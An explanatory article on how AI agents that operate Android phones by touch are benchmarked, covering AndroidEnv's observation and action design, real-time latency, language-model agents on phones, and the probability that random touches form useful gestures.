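# Benchmarking Agents That Operate Android Phones by Touch

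## Why researchers test agents on Android phones

A phone benchmark is a set of tasks on a phone and a way to score a computer program, called an agent, that attempts them. The agent receives what is on the screen and responds with touches, such as tapping an icon, swiping through a list or dragging a slider. The phone is usually simulated and runs Android, Google's operating system for mobile devices. The tasks range from arcade games to errands such as setting a timer.

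In 2021 the AI company DeepMind released AndroidEnv, an open-source platform for testing agents on Android. In *AndroidEnv*, Toyama, Hamel and colleagues (2021) tried it out with agents that learned phone games by trial and error. Many of the agents that researchers now test on phones instead use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which receives a written instruction and operates the phone to carry it out.

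### The parts of a test

Toyama and colleagues give setting an alarm as an example of a task. The software around the simulated phone opens the Clock app, and an *episode*, meaning one attempt, begins. The agent receives an *observation*, which in AndroidEnv is mainly the picture on the screen. It responds with an *action*, such as touching the button that adds an alarm. The phone reacts, and the agent receives a new observation along with a *reward*, a number that measures how well the attempt is going. The loop repeats until the alarm exists or the time runs out. The simulated phone and the software that passes observations, rewards and actions back and forth make up the *environment*. The loop is not specific to phones. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a paper on a toolkit for developing and comparing learning agents, uses the same one.

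A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of each action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The policy uses the history because a screen shows only part of the phone's state. For example, a picture of the home screen doesn't show which apps the agent has already visited.

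*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is a 1 for a finished alarm and γ is 0.99. An agent that finishes at step 12 collects 0.99¹², or about 0.89, while one that takes unnecessary steps and finishes at step 100 collects about 0.37. An agent that never finishes collects 0, even if it came close.

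That zero makes learning much harder, because it doesn't show which touches were good. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes how training stalls when rewards are sparse, meaning rare, and the agent never stumbles on a sequence of actions that works. On web tasks such as booking a flight, a single mistake can spoil everything that follows. According to Hu and colleagues, tasks on graphical interfaces usually take 50 to 200 steps, typically with no reward before the end. An agent learns far more easily when rewards are dense, as in a game that gives a point for every caught ball.

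Three Android technologies are common in this field. An *emulator* is a program that runs a complete Android phone on an ordinary computer, so an agent can make thousands of mistakes without harming anyone's real data. *Android Debug Bridge*, or ADB, lets a computer send commands to control and inspect a real or emulated phone. AndroidEnv uses it to launch apps and to reset the phone between episodes. The *accessibility tree* is Android's structured list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on the screen. It exists for assistive software such as screen readers, but some agents receive it as an observation, either with the screen image or instead of it.

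### One interface for every app

Android phones appeal to researchers because one small set of touches works across their apps. Whether an agent is playing chess, setting a timer or playing pinball, it receives the same kind of picture and issues the same kind of touch.

AI systems have long been criticised for mastering only one thing. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, gave the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go but could not play another board game if someone explained the rules to it. Toyama and colleagues likewise note that reinforcement learning agents have beaten people in many domains but tend to over-specialise. To find out whether a method works across different problems, researchers need those problems in a common format. Otherwise they must rebuild the agent for every test, and cannot tell how much of the result is due to the method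 and how much to the rebuilding.

Android gives researchers many problems on which to test agents. Toyama and colleagues counted over two billion monthly users and more than two million apps. Other people wrote those apps for human customers, so it is harder for researchers to design tasks that suit a favourite algorithm, even by accident. Human players can also use the same screen, so researchers can compare agents' scores with theirs.

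A common interface does not make an agent general, though, because a researcher can still train a separate agent for each app. An interface that can do anything on a phone also allows, at any given moment, a huge number of touches that achieve nothing, and an agent that starts by acting at random will spend most of its time on them.

### From Atari to Android

Toyama and colleagues trace the approach to a suite of Atari 2600 video games that researchers introduced in 2013. It was the first platform on which an agent could attempt many tasks through the same observations and actions. The suite grew to 57 games, and the agent had 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button pressed. The game paused while the agent computed its next move. Researchers could run one neural network design, unchanged, on every game, and the suite became a standard test bed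 for reinforcement learning. It had limitations, however. Scores came from reading the game's internal memory, new tasks were hard to add, and 18 actions cover only a small part of what a person can do with a computer.

OpenAI's *Universe*, released in December 2016, connected an agent to a remote desktop, where it received the pixels of a 1024 by 768 screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. Any program that a person could use that way could become a test. The first release had about a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and web pages, but only a few hundred had a reward signal, according to the notes to its code. OpenAI's stated aim was a single agent that would carry its experience from one environment to the next, instead of starting from scratch each time and needing tens of millions of trials. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the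 most important product would be algorithms that could apply what they had learned in many domains to a new problem.

Universe included the Atari games, which reinforcement learning agents could already play in their original form, but Toyama and colleagues recall that no agent at the time could play them adequately by mouse and keyboard. To demonstrate any learning, OpenAI's researchers limited the actions to a small, fixed set of keys.

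OpenAI's published code, the *universe starter agent* (2016), relies on wrappers, which are pieces of code that change what passes between the agent and its environment. For most browser games, a wrapper limits the agent to six actions, which are pressing one of five keys (left, right, up, down and x) or pressing nothing. The full screen has 786,432 positions for the mouse pointer alone. For Atari games, another wrapper shrinks the picture to 42 by 42 grey pixels. With wrappers like these, an agent learned the table-tennis game Pong in about an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored only −11 on the same version, but the game ran at four times its normal speed, which put them at a disadvantage.

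The Pong result mainly showed that an agent could learn fast reactions over a remote connection with a delay, though the same agent struggled when it ran far from the machine hosting the game. It was hardly evidence that an agent could use a computer. Replacing the keyboard and mouse with six keys made the problem small again, like an Atari game, and removed the feature that made Universe universal. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from the number of actions, because the researchers shrank the picture at the same time. In fairness, OpenAI had said openly that the whole of Universe was beyond the techniques of the time. It later retired the software in favour of Retro, a library of old video games.

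*World of Bits* (2017) grew out of the same project and concentrated on the web. Unlike games, websites change, so a task that works today may be impossible next month. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write tasks as questions and demonstrate the answers on real websites, and they stored the web traffic so that an agent could later work on a frozen copy. Their agents learned partly by imitating the demonstrations and partly by reinforcement learning, and completed a range of the tasks. They concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. The same article reports that developers at OpenAI gave the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, a much later product, the codename "World of Bits 2".

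OpenAI had planned to add Android apps to Universe. In 2021, DeepMind released AndroidEnv, in which agents operate Android apps through a touchscreen instead of a keyboard and mouse. It launched with over 100 tasks in roughly 30 apps. Like Universe, it runs in real time and does not pause for the agent. Its reward system is an improvement, because Universe mostly used a neural network to read the score off the screen, whereas AndroidEnv can use messages logged by apps and the operating system. Toyama and colleagues thought Universe had been ahead of its time, and they chose some tasks within reach of existing agents and others well beyond them.

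### Two kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers two rather different things in this literature, and scores make little sense without knowing which one a researcher tested.

DeepMind's 2021 experiments used reinforcement learning agents that learned from scratch. Such an agent starts with no concept of a button and has to work out the task from the reward alone. After an enormous amount of practice it may play one game well, but that practice helps little with the next game. Its score measures how well a learning algorithm learns that particular game and its controls.

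A language-model agent is built on a model already trained on vast amounts of text and, usually, images. The model receives the task in words, such as "set an alarm for seven", together with a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and proposes the next action. A *harness*, meaning the prompts, memory and tools that developers build around the model, turns the proposals into touches. The agent may never have practised the task, and its score measures how well the model and the harness together carry out an instruction. The reward can also play a smaller part. In AndroidWorld, a later benchmark of everyday phone tasks, the evaluator uses it to determine whether the agent succeeded.

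The two kinds of agent differ in where learning starts and in whether the agent receives its task in words. Both can involve reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded action sequences more likely. Hu and colleagues report that most leading agents for graphical interfaces begin as pretrained models and then go through a round of it.

In OpenAI's Universe, reinforcement learning got stuck on some browser tasks because random actions hardly ever led to a reward. The agents solved those tasks after learning to imitate recordings of people. Pretraining gives a language model a similar head start from far more data. The model already associates a plus sign in a clock app with a new alarm, so it does not have to discover this by chance.

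### Agents on real phones

Language-model agents now operate phones that people own. McCullough's *The Intelligent OS* (2026) announced in February that Google's assistant Gemini would order food, groceries and rides by working through the screens of other companies' apps, at first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. McCullough gives as the reason that many apps have no dedicated connection to an assistant. Google's technical documentation, Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, describes a loop much like the one in the alarm example: the assistant captures a screenshot, infers an action, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text to the app, which runs on a virtual display in the background. The user must first give permission. App developers don't need to change anything, the same advantage that drew researchers to a common interface.

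The interface may work for every app, but Google allows it only on some. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found that the service had grown from six apps in March to 114 by 12 November, with 20 more in testing. In India, the list includes the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal on Zomato, it found the restaurant, the dish and the right portion size, and left the payment to the user. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) describes a similar experience with rides, groceries and coffee, though the orders took some back-and-forth.

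According to Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, programmers can use Google's ARTEMIS project to let outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, operate a real Android phone. Some products called Android agents don't operate the phone. Claude Duet, covered by Grush (2026) in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, has an Android app but works on a separate virtual machine.

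Singh and Siddiqui each ran a few errands, too few to yield a success rate, and a live shop changes its menu and prices between attempts. On a simulated phone, researchers can start every attempt from the same state and repeat the task as often as they like.

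## How the simulated phone runs and what the agent sees

AndroidEnv runs its tasks on the Android Emulator, a free program that comes with Android Studio, the software programmers use to write Android apps. Before a test, the researcher sets up a virtual phone and chooses its screen size and Android version. The virtual phone then runs in real time, as a physical phone does.

### One cycle, from screen to touch

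In Catch, one of AndroidEnv's simpler games, a ball falls and the player has to be underneath it. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The emulator draws a frame. The screen refreshes 60 to 120 times a second, so a new picture appears every 8 to 17 milliseconds. Capturing the screen more often than that yields only copies.
2. AndroidEnv captures the frame. How often it can do so depends on the screen's resolution, the speed of the computer, and whether graphics hardware does the drawing.
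3. The agent computes its next action. Toyama and colleagues call this stage deliberation.
4. AndroidEnv sends the action to the emulator. It is a touch, a lift of the finger or a repeat of the last action, with a position on the screen.
5. Android and the app interpret the input, and the screen changes or stays as it was.

Sending a burst of actions at step 4 doesn't give the agent finer control, because Android stores a limited number of them and processes them at its own rate.

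The ball falls the whole time, so the action always arrives in a slightly later game than the one in the picture. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which presents a benchmark of games that keep running while the agent decides, measures this gap with two quantities. If the agent observes the game at time t_o, the model responds at t_r, and the game applies the action at t_a, then

$$L = t_r - t_o, \qquad A = t_a - t_o$$

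L is the response latency and A is the age of the action, which determines whether the agent catches a falling ball. If the model responds after 0.3 seconds and the game applies the action 0.1 seconds later, the action is 0.4 seconds old, and a ball that falls 200 pixels a second is 80 pixels lower than in the picture.

### What the agent receives

Each AndroidEnv observation has three parts. *Pixels* is the screen image, as an array of red, green and blue values. *Timedelta* is the time since the previous observation. *Orientation* is the phone's rotation, which an agent may need to read text that runs sideways in the image.

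The timedelta is useful because the phone keeps running between pictures. A ball that is 40 pixels lower than in the previous picture is falling at 400 pixels a second if a tenth of a second has passed, and at 80 pixels a second if half a second has passed.

Toyama and colleagues shrank the screen image to 80 by 120 pixels for their experiments, about the size that learning agents use for Atari games, because none of their chosen tasks needed fine detail. That is enough to follow a ball, but it would make the text in a settings menu unreadable, since a letter 40 pixels high on a screen 2,400 pixels tall would shrink to two pixels.

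Some tasks also offer *extras*, information that helps with the task but is hard to extract from the picture. An extra might be a signal that the agent has pressed a button, the text on the screen as a string, or a simple numerical description of what the screen shows. AndroidEnv provides extras only on request, and many tasks may have none. Extras make learning easier, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the agent used them.

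AndroidWorld, a later benchmark of everyday tasks, connects to the emulator through AndroidEnv but gives the agent much more information. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) report in *AndroidWorld* that the agent receives the full screenshot of 2,400 by 1,080 pixels, the raw accessibility tree, and a processed list of the tree's elements. The list gives each element's text, position and properties, such as whether the user can click or scroll it. It may contain a clickable element with the text "Save" and its coordinates, whereas an agent on AndroidEnv has to work out that a grey rectangle is a button.

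The benchmark's reference agent, M3A, relies heavily on the list. Its software draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot so that the language model can name a number instead of a screen position. A second version of M3A works from the list alone.

How much the list helps depends on the app. Web pages inside an app often have an incomplete accessibility tree, which Rawles and colleagues suspect is why the numbered screenshots were more useful on web tasks than in ordinary apps. An agent with a complete list hardly needs to find buttons by sight, so its score is not directly comparable with that of an agent given only the screenshot.

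### A phone that does not wait

The Atari suite runs in *lock-step*, meaning the game pauses until the agent acts, whether that takes a millisecond or an hour. With AndroidEnv, researchers can choose how often the software fetches pictures and sends actions, but they can't pause Android or change its speed.

A slow decision can change the effect of an action. To tap an icon, the agent needs a touch followed by a lift, and Android uses the time between them to distinguish a tap from a long press. Suppose that anything over half a second counts as a long press. The agent touches an icon, receives a new picture, and takes 0.1 seconds to choose the lift. Android registers a tap, and the app opens. On another attempt, the computer is busy and the same choice takes 0.8 seconds, so Android registers a long press and the phone may open a menu instead. The agent chose the same actions at the same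 place both times, but only the first attempt earns a reward. The timedelta is the only part of the observation that explains the difference.

AndroidEnv has an optional remedy. The researcher sets a maximum number of steps per second, and AndroidEnv waits before fetching each new picture, so that the interval between observations comes close to

$$\Delta t = \frac{1}{\text{max\_steps\_per\_second}}$$

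With a maximum of 5 steps per second, the interval between steps is 0.2 seconds. Whether the agent takes 0.05 or 0.15 seconds to decide, the lift comes about 0.2 seconds after the touch, and Android registers a tap. The wait comes before the screen capture, so the agent gets an up-to-date image.

The maximum step rate has to suit the task. It only limits how fast steps can run, so a decision that takes 0.8 seconds still turns a tap into a long press. A very low maximum has the same effect even if the agent decides quickly, because at one step per second every touch would last too long to be a tap.

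Running in real time also makes training slow. An agent that needs 10 million steps and takes 5 a second would train for about 23 days on one emulator. Toyama and colleagues collected their training data with 128 copies of the agent running at once, which would cut the time to about 4.3 hours. They also averaged four runs for each configuration, which would take more than 17 hours if done one after another. A lock-step simulation, by contrast, can run as fast as the computer allows.

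Adding emulators only shortens the training. Each phone still runs at normal speed, so an agent that is too slow to catch the ball on one phone will be too slow on all 128.

### When the agent is a slow language model

The agents in DeepMind's experiments used neural networks that were designed for Atari games and are small by today's standards. A large language model takes much longer to respond. M3A calls its model twice in every step, once to choose an action and once to summarise what the action changed. Rawles and colleagues report that it took 3.9 minutes on an average AndroidWorld task, while the version without pictures took 2.5 minutes. They also report that agents built on large language models take about three times as long as people.

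Rawles and colleagues also moved MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, onto Android, but left out tasks that needed near real-time interaction. One of these was chase-circle, in which the player follows a moving circle. Even people couldn't do it on the emulator. The team also dropped a task whose moving items were too hard to click there.

Two papers give a good idea of current speeds. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on real phones with popular commercial apps and timed the models' responses. *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran AndroidWorld tasks and timed the whole cycle from one screen to the next, including the wait for the app. The first three rows below come from *AndroidDaily* and the rest from *PastForward*, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

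| Model | Where the model ran | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Step-GUI-30A3 (fastest of the twelve) | data-centre GPUs | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | the provider's servers | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (slowest of the twelve) | the provider's servers | 30.0 |
| Three models with 8 billion parameters | a server | 5.5 to 6.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Galaxy S26 Ultra phone | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Xiaomi 15 phone | 15.1 |
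| Qwen3-VL-2B | Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board | 19.7 |

At Gemini 3 Flash's speed, an agent would complete only about 16 steps in M3A's 3.9 minutes. Small models that run on the phone keep the user's screen private, but they are no faster.

Park and colleagues separately timed each part of an average step on the Galaxy. The model took 2.62 seconds to process the instruction and the screen and 5.95 seconds to write its response. The next screen took another 2.52 seconds to arrive. *MobileExplorer* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, with tens of seconds of planning per step and only one or two seconds for a tap or a change of screen. The PastForward system cuts the Galaxy's step to 6.7 seconds, mainly by reusing text the model has written before. It also starts work on a predicted next screen while the app is still responding, and discards that work if the prediction was wrong.

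Much faster agents are possible. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) describes a small model that scores a short list of possible actions instead of writing text. It took about 50 to 75 milliseconds to choose an action, while a model with 7 billion parameters took 207 to 507 milliseconds on the same hardware. At the smaller model's speed, waiting for the app would take up most of each step.

Slow responses cause problems on real phones, even in errands that seem to have no deadline. Sui and colleagues describe an agent that chose the right cinema from a list. While the agent was computing, the app inserted an AI-written answer above the list, which pushed the cinema down, so the tap landed on something else. The agent then needed extra steps to get back.

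Gemini 3 Pro also hit the benchmark's 40-minute limit on long tasks, and it completed fewer tasks than the faster Gemini 3 Flash. Each attempt could have at most 60 steps, so an attempt could time out only if it averaged more than 40 seconds a step, well above the model's average of 30 seconds.

### Abilities that a waiting task does not test

AndroidWorld's emulator keeps running while the agent deliberates, but an unfinished calendar entry is the same after 30 seconds as after two. The benchmark limits the number of steps, typically to twice as many as a person needed, so a fast agent and a slow one can earn the same score. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) therefore class AndroidWorld as a benchmark whose state advances while the agent computes but in which a late action doesn't affect success.

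The software around the phone often removes the remaining timing problem. AndroidWorld can delay the observation until the elements on the screen have settled. *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), a test of phone agents' safety, waits a fixed 10 seconds before each capture and closes random advertisements automatically. These measures make results easier to reproduce, but they also mean the agent rarely has to cope with a half-loaded page or an advertisement that appears at the wrong moment.

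Chen and Wang tested how an agent performs when the screen keeps changing while the agent computes. They built five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears or hitting a moving balloon, and ran them in three conditions. In *Paused*, the task stops while the agent computes. In *Replay*, the agent receives changing pictures, but an action that was right for the first picture still counts. In *Live*, the action has to be right when it arrives. Each agent first had to pass the paused version, so a later failure could not be due to misunderstanding the task.

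With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because its response took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted four. On the balloon task, success also fell from 100% to 0%. The click arrived before the deadline, but the balloon had already moved.

Running the model again on a newer picture could make things worse. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click hit it every time, but rerunning the model added so much delay that every click missed. Keeping the original decision and correcting only the click's position from the newest picture, just before the click, raised success at higher speeds from 0% to 100% without a faster response. However, this correction relied on code written for each task and would not help if the right action had changed.

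These failures make it fairly clear that a waiting task never requires the agent to notice something that appears briefly, revise a decision when new information makes it outdated, aim at where a moving target will be, act before a deadline, or decide how long to think.

The agent also does not have to decide how long to watch. By contrast, *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a copy of a short-video app in which clips keep playing between actions, and the agent chooses how much of them to record. People completed 94.0% of the tasks and the best model 69.3%. The models often watched far more or far less than a task required. The paper mistakenly groups AndroidEnv with benchmarks whose screens freeze between actions, although the ball in Catch keeps falling between actions.

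In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how short a deadline an agent can meet. A prompt on a computer screen asked for one of three keys. An ordinary agent, which called its model after the prompt appeared, typically needed 567 to 730 milliseconds. With a 500-millisecond window, it succeeded in none of 42 trials. When the same model prepared a response to each possible prompt in advance, leaving only a quick choice, it succeeded in 28. This works only if someone can list the possible events beforehand, which is harder for a phone with many apps than for three keys.

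There is still a good case for pausing. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, can pause the game while the model computes, because otherwise a slower model would face a harder position by the time it acted, and its score would reflect speed as well as skill.

Other results suggest that speed is only part of the difficulty. *Orak* (2025) tested three older models on the strategy game StarCraft at an easy level, and all of them got perfect scores when the game paused for them. In real time only GPT-4o kept its perfect score, even though it was slower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 27.2 seconds a step compared with 19.6. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna solved only 29.8% of the real-time tasks even when the environment paused for it. A live score alone doesn't show whether an agent is too slow or can't do the task at all, so researchers need to run both versions to find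 out.

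## How touches become gestures, with continuous or discrete actions

AndroidEnv has no command for a tap or a swipe, so the agent has to assemble each one from separate touches and lifts. Even a touch that arrives in time may therefore achieve nothing, and some tasks are much harder than they look. Most later benchmarks avoid this problem by offering ready-made commands.

### The raw action

An AndroidEnv action consists of a position and an action type:

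$$a=(x,\,y,\,\text{type}),\qquad (x,y)\in[0,1]\times[0,1],\qquad \text{type}\in\{\text{TOUCH},\,\text{LIFT},\,\text{REPEAT}\}$$

The position is given as fractions of the screen's width and height. On a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, (0.5, 0.25) is 540 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top. TOUCH puts a simulated finger at the position, or moves the finger there if it is already on the screen. LIFT takes the finger away, and REPEAT repeats the last action.

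A LIFT action also includes a position, but the position has no effect. Toyama and colleagues point out that LIFT in the top-left corner does the same thing as LIFT in the middle, because the finger isn't touching the screen. An agent that learns from scratch can't know this beforehand.

Few single actions do anything useful because Android responds mostly to gestures, which are sequences of raw actions. The sequences below are for an agent that takes five actions a second, and again assume that a touch lasting over half a second counts as a long press.

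| Gesture | Raw actions |
|---|---|
| Tap at p | TOUCH p, LIFT |
| Long press at p | TOUCH p, REPEAT, REPEAT, LIFT |
| Swipe from p to q | TOUCH p, TOUCH at points on the way, TOUCH q, LIFT |
| Drag an item from p to q | TOUCH p, REPEAT, REPEAT, TOUCH at points on the way, TOUCH q, LIFT |

The two REPEATs in the drag give the app time to pick the item up, as when a user moves an icon on the home screen. Some apps pick it up at once, so in those apps a drag is a slow swipe. According to Android Authority, a user flings by dragging and then lifting the finger quickly.

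The app receives the finger's movements as a stream of events. The sample code in Android Developers' *Detect common gestures* logs a DOWN event when the finger lands, MOVE events as it travels and an UP event when it leaves. A tap differs from a long press in how long the finger stays down, and from a swipe in how far it moves. Because fingers never stay perfectly still, Android lets a touch drift by a certain number of pixels before treating it as movement. *Tracking Movement*, a lesson for Android programmers, calls this allowance the "touch slop".

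A gesture's effect also depends on whether the finger is up when it begins. *Learning how to Interact with a Complex Interface using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Comanici, Glaese et al., 2022) defines a swipe as a LIFT, a TOUCH at the start point, any further TOUCHes, a TOUCH at the end point and another LIFT. Without the first LIFT, if an earlier action had left the finger on the screen, the swipe would become the last part of a longer one.

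REPEAT is easy to misuse. Hugging Face's *Android Environment for OpenEnv*, a package that builds gestures on top of AndroidEnv, makes a swipe from one TOUCH followed by several REPEATs, each with a new position. If REPEAT copies the last action, as DeepMind defines it, the finger would stay where it first landed. A series of TOUCHes moves the finger however REPEAT is defined.

### Why the raw action suits neither family of algorithm

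Some reinforcement learning algorithms choose from a list, and others output numbers. Each AndroidEnv action combines a *discrete* type, which comes from a short list, with a *continuous* position, which can be any point in an unbroken range.

DQN, an algorithm known for playing Atari games, estimates how much reward will follow each action on a list and usually takes the best one. This works for a joystick with 18 settings. But a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels has 2,592,000 positions, so with three action types the list would have almost 7.8 million entries. Most would be nearly identical to their neighbours, and the agent would have to try a great many to learn anything about them.

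DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, has one network that outputs numbers and another that estimates the reward those numbers will bring. Training adjusts the numbers in whichever direction raises the estimate. This suits a position well, because changing x from 0.40 to 0.41 moves the touch 11 pixels and may bring it closer to a button. It suits the choice between touching and lifting less well, because no action lies partway between the two.

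DeepMind's researchers tested three algorithms of each kind, and used wrappers to give each kind the sort of action it could handle.

### Rounding for continuous agents

For the continuous agents, a wrapper turned the action type into a third number between 0 and 1. AndroidEnv rounded that number to the nearest integer and sent the corresponding type to the phone. In Hugging Face's package, the codes are 0 for TOUCH, 1 for LIFT and 2 for REPEAT. Under these codes, a number below 0.5 means TOUCH and a number above 0.5 means LIFT, but a continuous agent can never choose REPEAT because that would take at least 1.5.

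Losing REPEAT matters most when the agent has to hold its finger still. It must then touch the same point again, but an algorithm with continuous outputs rarely produces exactly the same coordinates twice. If x changes from 0.50 to 0.53 between two touches, the finger moves 32 pixels. That may exceed the touch slop, which would turn the intended long press into a short swipe.

Rounding also weakens the guidance the algorithm relies on. Changing the third number from 0.10 to 0.40 has no effect, while changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 lifts the finger. The agent therefore learns nothing about the touch type from small adjustments until one crosses 0.5. An agent that has settled on a number near 0 may keep touching and never discover what lifting does. This probably partly explains why continuous agents did well only on games that didn't need complex gestures.

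### A grid for discrete agents

For the discrete agents, Toyama and colleagues divided the screen into 6 columns and 9 rows. The agent chose one of the 54 cells and either TOUCH or LIFT, which gives

$$6\times 9\times 2=108$$

actions. REPEAT is missing here too. All 54 versions of LIFT do the same thing, so the 108 actions have only 55 different effects.

The screen image doesn't normally show where the agent's finger is, or whether it is touching. Some agents also had no memory, so they couldn't tell whether they were halfway through a drag. The researchers therefore added the location of the last action to each observation, as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen cell's position.

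### How rarely random touches make a gesture

An agent that learns from scratch acts more or less at random at first, and the grid makes it possible to calculate how often those actions produce a useful gesture.

Suppose the finger is up and the agent picks uniformly among the 108 actions. Any LIFT it chooses now does nothing, so the next gesture begins with its first TOUCH, which lands on a given cell with probability 1/54. The agent must then choose LIFT straight away, which has a probability of 1/2. The next gesture is therefore a tap on the given cell with probability

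$$\frac{1}{54}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{108}$$

A drag from cell A to cell B, in its simplest form, is a TOUCH on A, a TOUCH on B and a LIFT. The second touch is one particular action out of 108, so the probability is

$$\frac{1}{54}\times\frac{1}{108}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{11{,}664}$$

Both probabilities halve if the agent has to get the gesture right immediately, without any idle LIFTs first. The first touch then has a probability of 1/108, so the probability is 1/216 for the tap and 1/23,328 for the drag.

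Every further cell that the finger has to visit in order multiplies the odds against the gesture by 108. For a path through n given cells, the probability that the next gesture is the right one is

$$P_n=\frac{1}{108^{\,n}}$$

A drag from A to B through one particular cell has a probability of about 1 in 1.26 million. If the finger may wander anywhere on the way, the probability is 1 in 5,832, but many apps would not accept such a path.

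A random gesture takes four raw actions on average: one idle LIFT, the TOUCH that starts it, and two more up to and including the LIFT that ends it. At five actions a second, a random agent takes about 86 seconds to produce a given tap, about 2.6 hours to produce a given two-cell drag, and almost 12 days to produce a given three-cell drag. DeepMind's 128 parallel emulators would reduce the 12 days to a little over two hours. But a reward may need several correct gestures in a row, and the probabilities multiply again. Toyama and colleagues give the example of chess, where the agent has to learn to drag and drop the pieces as well as how to win.

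The repeated LIFTs make a random agent much more likely to tap. If the list had only one LIFT, there would be 55 actions, and a finger on the screen would have a 1 in 55 chance of lifting at each step. The chance that the next gesture is a given tap would fall from 1 in 108 to 1 in 2,970.

Dropping REPEAT has the opposite effect. A long press in the table above keeps the finger on one point for three actions. Without REPEAT, the random agent has to pick the same cell three times in a row, which is as unlikely as the three-cell drag. With REPEAT there would be 162 actions, but any of the 54 REPEATs would hold the finger in place, so the chance would be about 1 in 1,400. Dropping REPEAT makes a long press roughly 900 times rarer, so having fewer actions does not always make exploration easier.

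### What the grid misses

On a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, each cell of the 6 by 9 grid is 180 pixels wide and 267 high. Google's *Touch target size* recommends that app designers make buttons at least 48 dp square. A dp is a unit that keeps its physical size on different screens, and 48 dp is about 9 millimetres, or 126 pixels at 420 dots per inch. Each cell has about three times the area of a button of this minimum size.

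If each cell stands for one touch point at its centre, the agent cannot touch some buttons. For example, a Save button centred at (0.82, 0.94) spans pixels 823 to 949 horizontally on this screen. The nearest columns of touch points are at 810 and 990, so any touch misses the button by at least 13 pixels.

For a standard button placed at random, the chance of covering a touch point is

$$\frac{126}{180}\times\frac{126}{267}\approx 0.33$$

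so the grid agent can't press about two out of three such buttons. It also can't play a full game of chess on a board as wide as the screen, because the board has eight columns of squares and the grid has six columns of points. The same goes for the ten letters in the top row of the on-screen keyboard.

A continuous agent can reach every button, but when acting at random it is no more likely on average than a grid agent to tap a given one. Its chance of tapping a given standard button with its next gesture is about 1 in 327. The grid agent's chance is 1 in 108 for the third of buttons it can reach and zero for the rest, which averages out to the same figure. The grid agent's advantage is that it can return to exactly the same point, so it can build up experience with a short list of actions.

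A finer grid of 9 columns and 20 rows would have cells 120 pixels square, so every standard button would contain a touch point. But the list would grow to 360 actions, the chance of a given two-cell drag would fall to 1 in 129,600, and the 2.6 hours of random play would become about 29.

The games DeepMind chose didn't need such precision, but the unreachable buttons make the grid scores a limited measure of performance in ordinary apps, where tapping a Save button may be the only way to finish a task.

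### From touches to commands

Researchers have since built interfaces that take over more and more of the work. The same Save button looks quite different in each of them:

| Interface | How an agent saves the entry |
|---|---|
| Raw touches | TOUCH at (0.82, 0.94), then LIFT |
| Grid cells | TOUCH in cell 53, then LIFT (misses by 13 pixels) |
| Gesture commands with coordinates | Click at x = 886, y = 2256 |
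| Commands that name an element | Click element 7 |
| App functions | Call a function that stores the entry, without pressing anything |

Raw touches test the most skills, because the agent has to find the button, aim at it, put the gesture together and time it correctly. A score of zero doesn't show which of these the agent failed at. The grid removes most of the aiming, so it doesn't test precision.

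An AndroidEnv wrapper can group LIFT, TOUCH and LIFT into a single tap, so the agent doesn't have to assemble it. This leaves 54 actions. A random agent then finds a given tap once in 54 tries on average, but it can't swipe at all. Comanici and colleagues used the same grid with 54 taps, 54 × 54 = 2,916 swipes and flings in eight directions, although their agent first had to learn to perform these gestures. An agent choosing uniformly from the 2,978 gestures would find a given swipe about four times as often as one choosing raw actions, but a given tap much less often, because most of the gestures are swipes.

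With Hugging Face's package, the agent names a gesture and gives coordinates, and the package sends the raw actions, two for a tap and at least ten for a swipe. A long press lasts one second unless the agent specifies another duration. The package types text through ADB instead of the on-screen keyboard. It can't pinch to zoom or rotate a picture with two fingers, because AndroidEnv has only one touch point.

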